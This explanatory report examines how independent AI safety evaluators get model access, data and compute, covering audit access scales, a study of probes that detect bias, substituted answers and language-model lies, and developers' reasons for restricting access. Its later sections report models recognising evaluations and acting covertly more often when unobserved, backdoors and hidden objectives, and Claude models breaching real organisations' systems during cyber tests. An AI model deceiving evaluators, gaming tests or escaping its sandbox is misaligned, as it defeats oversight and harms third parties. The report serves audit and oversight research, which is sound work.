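# Access to training data and compute for independent AI safety organisations

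## What do safety organisations need, and who holds it?

Independent AI safety organisations, usually nonprofits or university groups, test, audit or research the safety of AI systems from outside the AI companies. Much of their work concerns frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. To check such a model, an outside organisation needs access to it, data about how it came to behave as it does, and compute, meaning processing capacity. Frontier developers control nearly all of the access and data, and a handful of large technology companies own most of the compute.

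A model of this kind consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. The developer first pretrains the model on huge amounts of text, then fine-tunes it on chosen examples, and then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. A rollout is the record of one attempt, and a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. If a developer publishes the finished weights for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind instead keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell answers through a programming interface (API).

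The case for outside checks rests largely on developers' conflict of interest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that a company judging whether its model is safe is also competing to release it, and that its safety staff can come under pressure to approve a launch on schedule. They propose audits, which are structured checks of a developer's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria, using non-public information where needed.

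### Who does the checking

The organisations specialise. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' risk assessments. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception, SecureBio tests for biological risks, and Transluce concentrates on methods for examining a model's internals. Redwood Research studies what it calls AI control, ways to keep a model from doing damage even if it works against the people running it. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, tries to make audits of frontier developers feasible and universal. Its co-founder Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, describes it as a think tank that plans pilot audits but does not aim to become the auditor (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*). University groups, including some at MIT and Princeton, develop and publish methods. Academics have mostly worked on models with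 open weights, data and training methods.

The field is small. From public information, Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo at 15 to 20. They estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI, including staff at government institutes. The best known of these institutes are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Government institutes test models on behalf of a state and can bring in national-security expertise that a nonprofit lacks. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed this advantage after the institute's first year of work.

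Paid contractors such as Irregular, Gray Swan and Haize Labs test AI systems commercially, often with the developer as the client. Funding doesn't cleanly separate them from safety organisations, because outside assessors as a group rely on both philanthropy and company payments. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, but it does accept free access and tokens, the units in which companies meter use of a model. AVERI's donors include current and former employees of frontier companies, and five AI companies have offered it API credits, which are prepaid use of their models. The two groups probably differ more clearly in who chooses the questions and who decides whether to publish the answers than in who funds them.

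### Four kinds of access

The usual vocabulary comes from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), which took three terms from software testing and added a fourth. Suppose a developer says its model will not help anyone culture a dangerous virus.

An evaluator with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. They can test whether the model still refuses a harmful request when a user rephrases it or splits it into harmless-looking parts, but they cannot show that it always refuses, because there are too many possible phrasings to test. They also cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter.

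Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to each possible next word, or the reasoning text it wrote before answering. An evaluator can then investigate whether the model could have produced the answer but didn't.

White-box access covers a model's weights, its architecture and its internal activations, which are the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. With this access, a safety organisation can test whether a model that refuses to answer still contains the relevant knowledge, and whether a short round of further training would bring it out. Someone who stole the weights could do the same training, so the answer matters even if the model always refuses in ordinary use.

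Outside-the-box access means access to a model's training data, source code, logs and documents, and to the developer's staff. If the developer claims to have removed virology papers from the training data, only this kind of access lets an evaluator check directly.

Papers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, say black-box access may include reasoning text, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Casper and colleagues place fine-tuning under white-box access, but Brundage and colleagues list custom fine-tuning outside the box. Training data is the most confusing case. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* includes it in white-box access, but the paper's table of access levels does not, and *From Transparency to Accountability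 and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically excludes it. Readers therefore cannot tell from the term "white-box access" alone whether an evaluator saw any training data.

In practice, most evaluators get black-box access. Brundage and colleagues found that, around the end of 2025, outsiders rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documentation of how a developer had trained its model. In a few pilots, evaluators also received reasoning text, versions of a model with its refusals removed and, in one case, an interview with a staff member.

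Short testing periods also limit the work. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. UK AISI had earlier estimated that its lightest, automated round of tests would take one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and that full testing by human experts would take several weeks. Proposals for standard levels of access now exist, and *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) also examines how far more data or compute can make up for a closed model.

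### Three kinds of data, three uses of compute

"Data" covers several kinds of material, which are held in different places and raise different problems. Training data is everything a model learned from, including pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and the simulated tasks, or environments, used in reinforcement learning. Evaluators need it to find out why a model behaves as it does and to check whether the training data included the answers to a test.

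Usage data is a record of how people and programs use a model after release. It can help answer questions that laboratory tests cannot settle, such as how often people try to misuse the model or how many users rely on it in a crisis.

Test questions are the one kind of data the evaluator holds itself, and the difficulty is keeping them out of the developer's training data. To test a closed model, the evaluator has to send its questions to the developer's servers. If they end up in the training data, the next model may do well on the test because it has seen the questions before. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often decline to promise not to train on such material.

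Compute needs also depend on the purpose. Running a model takes the least compute per attempt, but a serious test requires many attempts. To learn how reliably a system completes long programming tasks, for example, an evaluator has to run it repeatedly on many of them. Closed models run on the developer's machines, and the evaluator pays by volume or uses API credits. The evaluator can reach the developer's rate limit before running out of money.

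Studying a model's internals requires more access, either to the weights on hardware the evaluator controls or to an interface through which the developer runs the analysis. Some methods also work backwards through the model to calculate how each internal value affected the output, which takes considerably more memory than producing an answer.

Training is by far the most expensive use of compute. The most direct way to test whether part of the data caused a behaviour is to train the model twice, once with that part and once without it. Nobody outside the frontier developers can do this at full scale, so outside researchers train much smaller models and have to argue that the result applies to full-scale models.

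| Kind of safety work | Access to the developer's system | Data | Main use of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Black-box at least; grey-box to interpret failures | Evaluator's own test questions | Running the model many times |
| Automated search for inputs that defeat safeguards | Black-box for simple methods, white-box for the strongest | Evaluator's own set of harmful requests | Running the model and tracing its internals |
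| Interpretability (working out what the internals represent) | White-box | Sample texts to feed the model | Studying internals |
| Checking whether a model saw the test in training | Outside-the-box | Training data and test questions | Searching text; little model compute |
| Finding the cause of a behaviour in training | White-box, with checkpoints, and outside-the-box | Training data and rollouts | Training models |
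| Measuring real-world misuse | Outside-the-box | Usage data | Running a model to sort records |
| Reviewing a company's safety practices | Outside-the-box | Documents, logs, interviews | Almost none |

A shortage of compute is thus a severe obstacle to some of this work but irrelevant to the rest, such as reading a developer's incident logs.

### Who owns the computers and the data

Large technology companies spend far more on data centres than independent organisations can. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reported at the end of October that Amazon expects capital expenditure of about $220 billion in 2026 and Microsoft about $170 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the year's combined guidance for Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta at between $720 billion and $740 billion. The four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more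 than a year earlier. These sums overstate spending on AI because they also cover other assets, such as warehouses. Even so, UK AISI's annual funding of £66 million, which is generous by the standards of evaluators, would cover the four companies' capital expenditure for about an hour.

Ownership of the chips is similarly lopsided. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources going into AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, by the count in Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

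Companies that own AI chips don't necessarily use them to build frontier models. Google's share is split between Google DeepMind, other internal work and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A good deal of AI compute lies outside the leading developers, although Epoch AI expects that they may capture a much larger share within a few years. A safety organisation with money can therefore rent capacity, but it has to compete with other customers, and Microsoft's finance chief said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Renting capacity also doesn't give the organisation access to a closed model's weights or the data used to train it.

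Training data ends up with the same companies because they create most of it while building and selling models. Anyone can collect public web pages, but only the developer knows which pages it kept and how heavily it weighted each source. Developers buy or commission many of the later fine-tuning examples. Rollouts are the model's own outputs during training, so whoever has the compute to run reinforcement learning at scale produces and stores them. Usage data accumulates on the servers of whoever runs the product. None of this data leaves the company automatically, and developers of open-weight models commonly publish the weights without the training data.

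Open weights make safety organisations less dependent on developers for much of their work. METR has evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen family without the companies' involvement. An evaluator who wants more access to a closed model than the public product gives has to ask the developer.

That gives the developer control over the examination at several points. It decides whether the evaluator sees the model before release, negotiates scope and publication in contracts that outsiders can seldom read, and runs the machines. Brundage and colleagues describe developers updating a model in the middle of an evaluation, or substituting a weaker version without notice when their servers were overloaded, and evaluators had limited means of detecting either. They add that an assessor who hopes to see the next model may feel pressure to soften its criticism of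 this one. This is a reasonable inference from the incentives, but not evidence that any particular evaluator gave way. Brundage and colleagues also draw partly on their own experience. Several of them work at METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they know the conditions at first hand and would gain from better ones.

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with access close to that of its staff. Such an evaluator can see far more, but in a voluntary arrangement still needs the developer's permission. Financial auditors also depend on their clients, and some have failed badly because of it, but mandatory audits, standard contract terms and a regulator at least limit what the client can withhold. Evaluators of frontier AI had few such protections at the start of 2026. Developers mostly decided which version of the model the evaluators tested, which documents they read and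 how many days they had.

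## How much access, data and compute does an audit take?

How much these restrictions hinder an evaluator depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Someone checking a lending model for bias may need only its decisions on many applications, while someone looking for deliberate deception may need to examine the computations behind each answer. Salil Goyal, Sarah Cen and Daniel Ho tried to measure this difference in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026. They gave simulated auditors varying amounts of access, data and compute, and recorded how well each combination worked.

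In the study, "data" means the number of queries the auditor can put to the model, and "compute" means the size of the auditor's own analysis tool. Neither refers to the developer's training data or to a budget for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models.

### Putting a value on each resource

The simulated auditor is a probe, a small neural network that uses information about the audited model to estimate properties such as how biased it is. The researchers train the probe on examples with known answers, then score it on examples it wasn't trained on.

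The probe can have different levels of access to the model. At the lowest level, it receives only the model's final answer. At the next, it also receives the raw score behind that answer, called a logit, or, for a language model, the probabilities the model gave to the words in its reply. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and those between the input and the output, called hidden layers, each produce their own intermediate values. Each further level of access adds the values from one more hidden layer, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.

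The researchers then train probes for every combination of access level ℓ, number of queries n and number of probe parameters (adjustable values) p. Each combination (ℓ, n, p) is one possible auditor's budget. They repeat the training 64 times for each combination, with different random choices each time, and P(ℓ, n, p) is the best score they achieve. Some other method might do better with the same budget, so P is a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve.

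A level curve joins all the points with the same P, as a contour line on a map joins places at the same height. If a curve runs from deep access and few queries to shallow access and many queries, an auditor could trade access for queries without changing P, and Goyal, Cen and Ho call the two resources fungible. If the curve runs parallel to the query axis, extra queries don't change P. Goyal, Cen and Ho hope that curves like these will give companies and auditors room to negotiate, since a company that refuses to reveal a model's internals might still agree to answer more queries.

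### Fairness gaps and substituted answers

The first experiment concerned a standard measure of bias. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another, its fairness gap is 0.15:

gap = | approval rate for group 1 − approval rate for group 0 |

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, which are models that answer yes or no, on synthetic data with five input values, one of which marked the group. They adjusted the training to give some classifiers large gaps and others small ones. The probe received between 4 and 100 queries with the classifier's responses and had to estimate the gap. Its score was the mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between estimate and truth:

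MAE = (1/N) × Σ | estimated gap − true gap |

An estimate of 0.20 for a true gap of 0.15 has an error of 0.05, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of these errors. With probes of 10,000 parameters or more, extra queries cut the MAE by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, but deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. With 100 queries and a large probe, the classifier's yes-or-no answers were enough for an accurate estimate.

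This makes sense because the gap is a difference in the model's outputs. An auditor could estimate it without a probe by subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's. With two queries per group, the standard error of that difference (its typical random error) can be as high as 0.5, and with 50 per group it is at most 0.1. With a larger sample, looking inside the model does little to improve the estimate.

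The benefit of compute in this experiment is harder to interpret. With 100 queries, the probe had 5,450 input values, so the smallest probes had room for only one neuron in each layer. Some of the improvement from larger probes probably comes from easing this bottleneck, and is weak evidence of how much analysis the task requires.

In the second experiment, the developer cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor submitted. For each query to 1,500 small classifiers, the researchers picked a substitute input that was close to the original and produced the opposite answer with similar confidence. They tested whether the probe could distinguish genuine responses from substituted ones.

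They scored the probe by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen substituted response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. How often the probe is right also depends on where the auditor sets the threshold for suspicion and on how often the developer cheats, so an AUROC of 0.9 does not mean that the probe is right 90% of the time.

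With only the classifier's yes-or-no answers, the AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of the probe's size or number of queries. Averaged over all query and probe budgets, access to the logit raised the AUROC by 0.08, the last hidden layer by 0.06 and the first hidden layer by 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together, these gains brought the average to about 0.69, including budgets of only one query per classifier. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

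How much each access level helped also depended on how carefully the developer cheated. In an earlier version, the researchers substituted the nearest input with the opposite answer, regardless of confidence. These substitutes had logits close to zero, so access to the logit alone was enough to detect nearly all of them.

### Lies told by language models

The third experiment used four open-weight language models from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a collection of honest and dishonest replies. In each transcript, a user asks whether a simple statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it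 otherwise gets right.

The researchers ran each transcript back through its model to recover the word probabilities and the values in six hidden layers. They gave the probe the question, the reply and whatever internal values its access level allowed, but never the instruction. They trained it on 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model and tested it on different statements.

With 3,000 transcripts and the largest probe, the text of the reply alone gave an average AUROC of 0.86. Adding word probabilities raised this to 0.90, and adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it to 0.98. The other five layers brought it only to 0.99. Making the probe 25 times larger added little to the AUROC, at most 0.035 at any access level, and logistic regression, a much simpler method, did about as well as the best probes.

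Suppose a company offers an auditor either one hidden layer with 100 transcripts, or 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities but no hidden layers. On average, the first offer gives an AUROC of 0.92 and the second 0.90. Given one lie and one honest reply, the probe would pick out the lie about 92 or 90 times in 100, respectively. Thirty times as much data does not quite make up for the missing layer. Without the word probabilities, the second offer would give an AUROC of only 0.86.

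The average conceals large differences between the models:

| Model | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, text and word probabilities | 3,000 transcripts, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (24B) | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Gemma (27B) | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama (70B) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Qwen (72B) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

For Mistral, data can replace the hidden layer, since about 1,000 transcripts with word probabilities match 100 with the layer. The two offers are about equal for Gemma, while for Qwen no amount of data in the experiment came close to matching the layer. Goyal, Cen and Ho note that an access requirement that suits one model may therefore be wrong for another. The problem is worse for a closed model, because an auditor would need the hidden layers to work out how many transcripts could replace them.

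These scores are all for the kind of lie the probes were trained on. The researchers then tested the same probes, without retraining, on three other kinds. In the first, a user announces a harmful plan and asks whether the model knows the answer to a hazardous question, and the model falsely says no. In the second, the model answers a multiple-choice question differently than it does in neutral conditions. In the third, it claims a character trait opposite to the one it normally claims.

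Probes that used every layer and the most data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies, which fell to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. Probes detected Qwen's false denials fairly well, at 0.87, and false claims about character at about 0.8. But on the multiple-choice lies, Llama's probes scored 0.49 and Mistral's 0.47, no better than chance.

More data or access sometimes lowered the probes' scores. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts lowered the average score on unfamiliar lies by 0.015 to 0.028 whenever the probe had any hidden layers. On multiple-choice lies, Llama's probes scored 0.57 with text and word probabilities but 0.49 with all the layers. Goyal, Cen and Ho suggest that the richer information let the probe fit too closely to lies told on instruction, perhaps by picking up traces of the instruction itself. Larger probes raised scores on unfamiliar lies by only 0.03 on average.

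The average of 0.67 may understate how well probes can detect lies in general. The multiple-choice replies were a single letter, which gives a probe little to analyse, and a false "I don't know" to someone planning an attack is more like a refusal than scheming. A probe trained on many kinds of lie might also generalise better. Still, an auditor examining a new model doesn't know in advance what form its deception would take, so the score on unfamiliar lies is probably a better guide to a real audit than the 0.99.

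### How far the results carry over

Almost all of the audited models were toy models. The classifiers in the first two experiments took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 neurons. The four language models are far closer to real products, but the researchers tested them on only one task, using ready-made transcripts.

The compute results are the least applicable to audits of frontier models. No probe had more than 200,000 parameters, and rerunning about 20,800 transcripts through the four language models took only 2.4 GPU-hours. The experiments did not include the cost of running a frontier model through thousands of long tasks, so the finding that larger probes rarely help has no bearing on whether an evaluator can afford it.

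The simulated auditors also had correct answers to learn from, which real auditors usually lack. In the fairness experiment, the researchers trained the probe on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured. In the lie-detection experiment, they trained the probe on labelled lies from the same model it would later be tested on. An outside evaluator facing a new closed model has one model and few or no confirmed lies. The evaluator could train a probe on open-weight models and apply it to the closed one, but the researchers trained a separate probe for each language model and did not test whether a probe transfers between models.

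At most, auditors in the experiments could read the model's internal values. They could not fine-tune the model, inspect its training data, read company documents or choose each query based on the last answer. Goyal, Cen and Ho mention most of these as possible extensions. Their method could handle them, provided that a researcher has full access to a comparable model and can measure what auditors lose under each restriction.

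### Is black-box access enough?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024, before these experiments, that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Charnock and colleagues cite their point that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which make a model misbehave in response to a particular trigger. A black-box evaluator would have to find the trigger by chance, while one with white-box access can also search for the backdoor by directly altering the model's internal numerical values.

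An auditing game run by Samuel Marks and colleagues in 2025 supports this view. In an auditing game, researchers give a model a hidden objective and challenge teams to discover it. Goyal, Cen and Ho report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team limited to the API did not. The successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the result does not show which mattered more. Teams may also differ in skill and luck, which makes one game weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

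Some evidence suggests that black-box access can work well. It was enough to estimate a fairness gap, and on Gemma the text of the replies alone gave an AUROC of 0.93. Goyal, Cen and Ho also cite a benchmark by Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim in which white-box probes for deception only weakly outperformed black-box ones. But those results concern reading a model's internals, and Casper and colleagues base their case as much on what an evaluator can do by changing them.

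By 2026 evaluators had a further argument for deeper access, because the models they were testing had begun to recognise tests. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), a joint policy post by Apollo Research and AVERI, calls this evaluation awareness. A model that can detect an evaluation may behave well during it and differently after release.

The clearest figures come from Apollo's work with OpenAI on the model o3. Researchers edited the model's reasoning text and measured how often it then acted covertly. Removing passages that suggested it might be in a test raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An evaluator who observed only the model's ordinary behaviour would have underestimated how often it acted covertly.

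A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic examined the internal activations of Claude Mythos Preview and found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for awareness that appeared in the reasoning text. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

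The two sets of results support requests for different kinds of access. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning text, which takes more than ordinary black-box access but does not involve the model's internals. Only the Anthropic experiments needed activations, and Anthropic ran those experiments itself. Outsiders seldom had access to activations, so they had to rely on the developer's account of whether a model was aware of being evaluated but did not say so.

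Evaluation awareness also limits how far an auditor can make up for less access with more queries. Extra queries reduce random error, which is why they worked so well for fairness gaps. But if a model behaves differently whenever someone tests it, more queries would give a more precise estimate of its behaviour under test without showing how it behaves elsewhere.

Access to activations has limits too. Some tools for detecting evaluation awareness are probes trained on contrasting sets of prompts. Probes can do worse on unfamiliar cases, as the fall from 0.99 to 0.67 in lie detection shows. A probe for evaluation awareness could fail in the same way if a future model represented the idea differently, although no experiment described here tests this. White-box access gives evaluators better tools, but they would still have to show that the tools work on the model they are auditing.

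Apollo Research recommends that evaluators receive, at minimum, raw reasoning text, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and intermediate activations. It also asks for "steerable" endpoints that would let an evaluator turn down a model's evaluation awareness, if the developer already has a way to do so. Its third recommendation is parity, meaning that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Parity keeps up with the technology without anyone having to revise a list, but a company that tests its own models superficially would have to give outsiders very little access.

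Apollo evaluates models for developers and would itself benefit from the wider access it recommends. The experiments alone don't justify its full minimum list for every audit, though Apollo limits its claim to loss-of-control evaluations, where deception is the main concern.

### Two scales of access and assurance

Two groups have tried to turn arguments like these into standard levels. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels, AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives. The levels are meant partly to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for but doesn't specify. Charnock and colleagues match them to the Code's categories of best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

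Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusions about a company. The level numbers do not correspond to those in the other scale. Each level in the table includes what the levels listed above it in the same scale provide.

| Level | Access to models | Other information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, reasoning text, checkpoints, versions without refusals, filters on or off | System prompt (the model's standing instructions), topics included in and excluded from training, assertions about internal tests | At least 20 working days |
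| AL2 | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words | Methods of internal tests, tool settings | At least 20 working days |
| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with custom objectives, full access to filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 working days |
| AAL-1 | Queries, reasoning text and logits for several versions, filters on or off | Some internal documents, interviews with key staff | A few weeks to a few months |
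| AAL-2 | Grey-box access to key systems | Samples of training logs, subsets of training data, compute records, interviews across the company | Months at least |
| AAL-3 | White-box access to all models | Detailed logs, authority to examine any area of concern | Several years |
| AAL-4 | Full understanding of the company's systems | Full understanding of its hardware and governance, with checks designed to catch active deception | Continuous |

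Assurance Levels require so much information about the company because an auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the developer. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an audit that finds the flagship product well controlled but does not examine a riskier internal model. A developer might also connect the model to a new tool or relax a filter after the audit, and the findings would then no longer describe the product in use.

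The two groups also differ on what is realistic. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach of frontier developers, though they knew of no company that had given outside evaluators more than 20 working days. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

Charnock and colleagues based their levels on the literature, discussions with experts and the wording of the Code, while Brundage and colleagues drew largely on practice in other industries. Neither group derived its levels from measurements. The experiments by Goyal, Cen and Ho offer a rough check on both sets of levels, but only on the parts that concern model access.

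Lie detection gains most from access to a single hidden layer. On familiar lies, this access raised the AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98, and the remaining layers added only 0.01. Charnock and colleagues provide activations only at AL3, together with gradients, custom fine-tuning, a breakdown of the training data and full internal reports. A company that rejects the whole package might still agree to return the values of one layer through an interface. A level between AL2 and AL3 would therefore be useful, at least for this kind of audit.

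One scale introduces word probabilities at AL2, while the other already includes the related logits at AAL-1. With 3,000 transcripts, word probabilities raised lie-detection scores by a modest 0.04 on average, and by more than twice that for Mistral. Charnock and colleagues also point out that an evaluator can use word probabilities to estimate how often a model would give a particular answer, which takes fewer queries than repeated sampling for the same precision.

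The experiment on substituted answers supports Brundage and colleagues' claim that audits at the lower Assurance Levels may catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. A probe with only the classifier's answers could not detect cheating, and adding the logit, which is roughly what AAL-1 provides, raised the average AUROC only to about 0.58. At AAL-2, auditors would also develop statistical signatures of models to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company deploys.

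For audits of fairness gaps, by contrast, AL1 and AAL-1 already give more model access than the auditor needs, and more queries would help more than a higher access level. Goyal, Cen and Ho conclude that rules should specify access, data and compute together for each audit objective. Charnock and colleagues include time in their access levels but not a number of queries, even though they acknowledge that rate limits can prevent statistically significant results.

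Charnock and colleagues are also more sceptical about trading one resource for another. They write that different aspects of access "do not appear to be substitutable", because some flaws, such as backdoors, remain very hard to find through queries even for an evaluator who has the complete training data. Yet they also suggest that deeper model access could partly offset a short testing period, since word probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs. Both statements can be true if substitution works for some questions and not others, as in the experiments. An evaluator can accept more queries in place of word probabilities when estimating how often a model makes a common error, but should be reluctant to give up access to the weights for any number of queries when searching for a backdoor.

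## Why do companies restrict access, and what does that prevent?

Frontier developers accept, at least in principle, that outside evaluators should get what their task requires. How much that is remains in dispute, and the developer usually decides. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, sets out the industry's position in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). It describes outside assessment as a complement to internal testing. It says that assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers should protect training data and weights as intellectual property. It also says that assessors must show they can handle privileged access securely before they receive any.

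The experiments described above give some support to the principle of minimum access, because seeing a model's internals added little to a fairness audit. But a developer that sets the minimum also limits what outsiders can find out about its model, so it matters which kinds of access each of the companies' reasons rules out.

### Trade secrets, stolen weights and copied models

A developer's training methods and choice of data would save a competitor a great deal of work. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, uses the term "capability reconstruction" for the risk that someone learns enough about how a company made a model to build a similar one. The paper's example involves an insider rather than an evaluator. US prosecutors charged a former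 Google employee with stealing secrets about the company's AI data centres.

Some companies already share trade secrets with outsiders. METR (2026) sorts the company data it works with into four categories, and the most sensitive covers model architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. Protecting trade secrets is a good reason to choose evaluators carefully and bind them by contract, but it can't explain why a company would refuse everyone.

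The theft of weights would do more damage, because the thief could run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak is a strong argument against sending copies of the weights to evaluators. It has less bearing on an interface that returns the values of a hidden layer while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An interface still carries some risk, since researchers have stolen part of a production language model by querying it.

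Competitors can also copy a model by training a weaker one on its answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this to OpenAI's models, and Anthropic later claimed that Chinese developers had held 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Both claims come from the companies themselves. They also concern people who signed up as customers, so refusing access to a safety organisation would not prevent this kind of copying.

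Distillation is a better reason for caution over hidden reasoning text and word probabilities, because someone copying a model can learn more from these than from finished answers. Hurel and colleagues suggest that developers review evaluators' query patterns and that contracts forbid logging outputs for distillation.

### Privacy, dangerous capabilities and time

Privacy is a serious objection to sharing usage data, which can include private conversations. It also applies to some training data, because researchers have extracted passages of training data from production models. But evaluators don't see customers' records when they send a model their own questions or read the activations those questions produce. The Frontier Model Forum's report doesn't discuss users' privacy, and Hurel and colleagues don't assess access to usage data.

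The conflict is more direct when evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, because they often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse, which is also the version a criminal would want. The tests themselves can also cause harm, as became clear in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had reached the internet from or around a third party's test environment and broken into the systems of three organisations. In passages reproduced by the blogger Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that it had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access. This was untrue because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner.

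OpenAI (2026) reported in August that its models had acted beyond the intended boundaries at two outside testing partners, and noted that some cyber evaluations deliberately lower a model's safeguards. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all compromised outside organisations during tests with the contractor Irregular. The developers blamed a misconfiguration, and Irregular said that no model had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment.

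Anthropic traced its incidents to only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, but a single run was enough to breach a real company. The incidents are a good reason to check a test's network isolation before it starts, but a poor reason to keep independent groups out, because the misunderstanding was between a developer and a contractor it had chosen. METR found no sign of similar break-ins in an initial scan of its own evaluations, and promised a fuller account.

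Staff time and release schedules are the most ordinary constraints. The Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests takes substantial time and compute. The evaluator also needs a nearly identical version of the model and detailed records of the original procedure, which are often hard to provide. Few organisations can do this work to the standard the Forum's members want.

The release date isn't always the reason evaluators run short of time, though. OpenAI reported that outside testing of GPT-5.5 ended only after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Evaluators could in principle start testing when employees start using the model. They might have to repeat some tests on the final version, but they would have more time to follow up unexpected results.

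### Matching safeguards to risks

Most of these reasons support particular precautions rather than a general refusal. Hurel and colleagues tried to match precautions to types of access. They held three workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts from developers, evaluators, government and cybersecurity. Google supported the project.

The resulting matrix rates eight kinds of access against eight security risks. A high rating means that the access would be a primary means of attack and that the attack would be much harder without it. A medium rating means that the access would help noticeably, and a low rating means that it would contribute indirectly. The table lists the high ratings, with some of the safeguards the paper proposes for those risks.

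| Access | Risks rated high | Proposed safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Bypassing the model's safeguards | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for disclosing flaws |
| Reading model internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, systems that block exports |
| Changing model internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, use for real attacks, access that outlasts the agreement | Isolated fine-tuning, vetting, credentials that expire automatically |
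| System prompt and settings | None | Multifactor authentication, regular access checks |
| Training data | Capability reconstruction, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, secure handling |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Security training, duty to report incidents |
| Tools and connected systems | Access that outlasts the agreement | Credentials that expire automatically |
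| Servers that run the model | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the agreement | Hardware security keys, close-down checklists |

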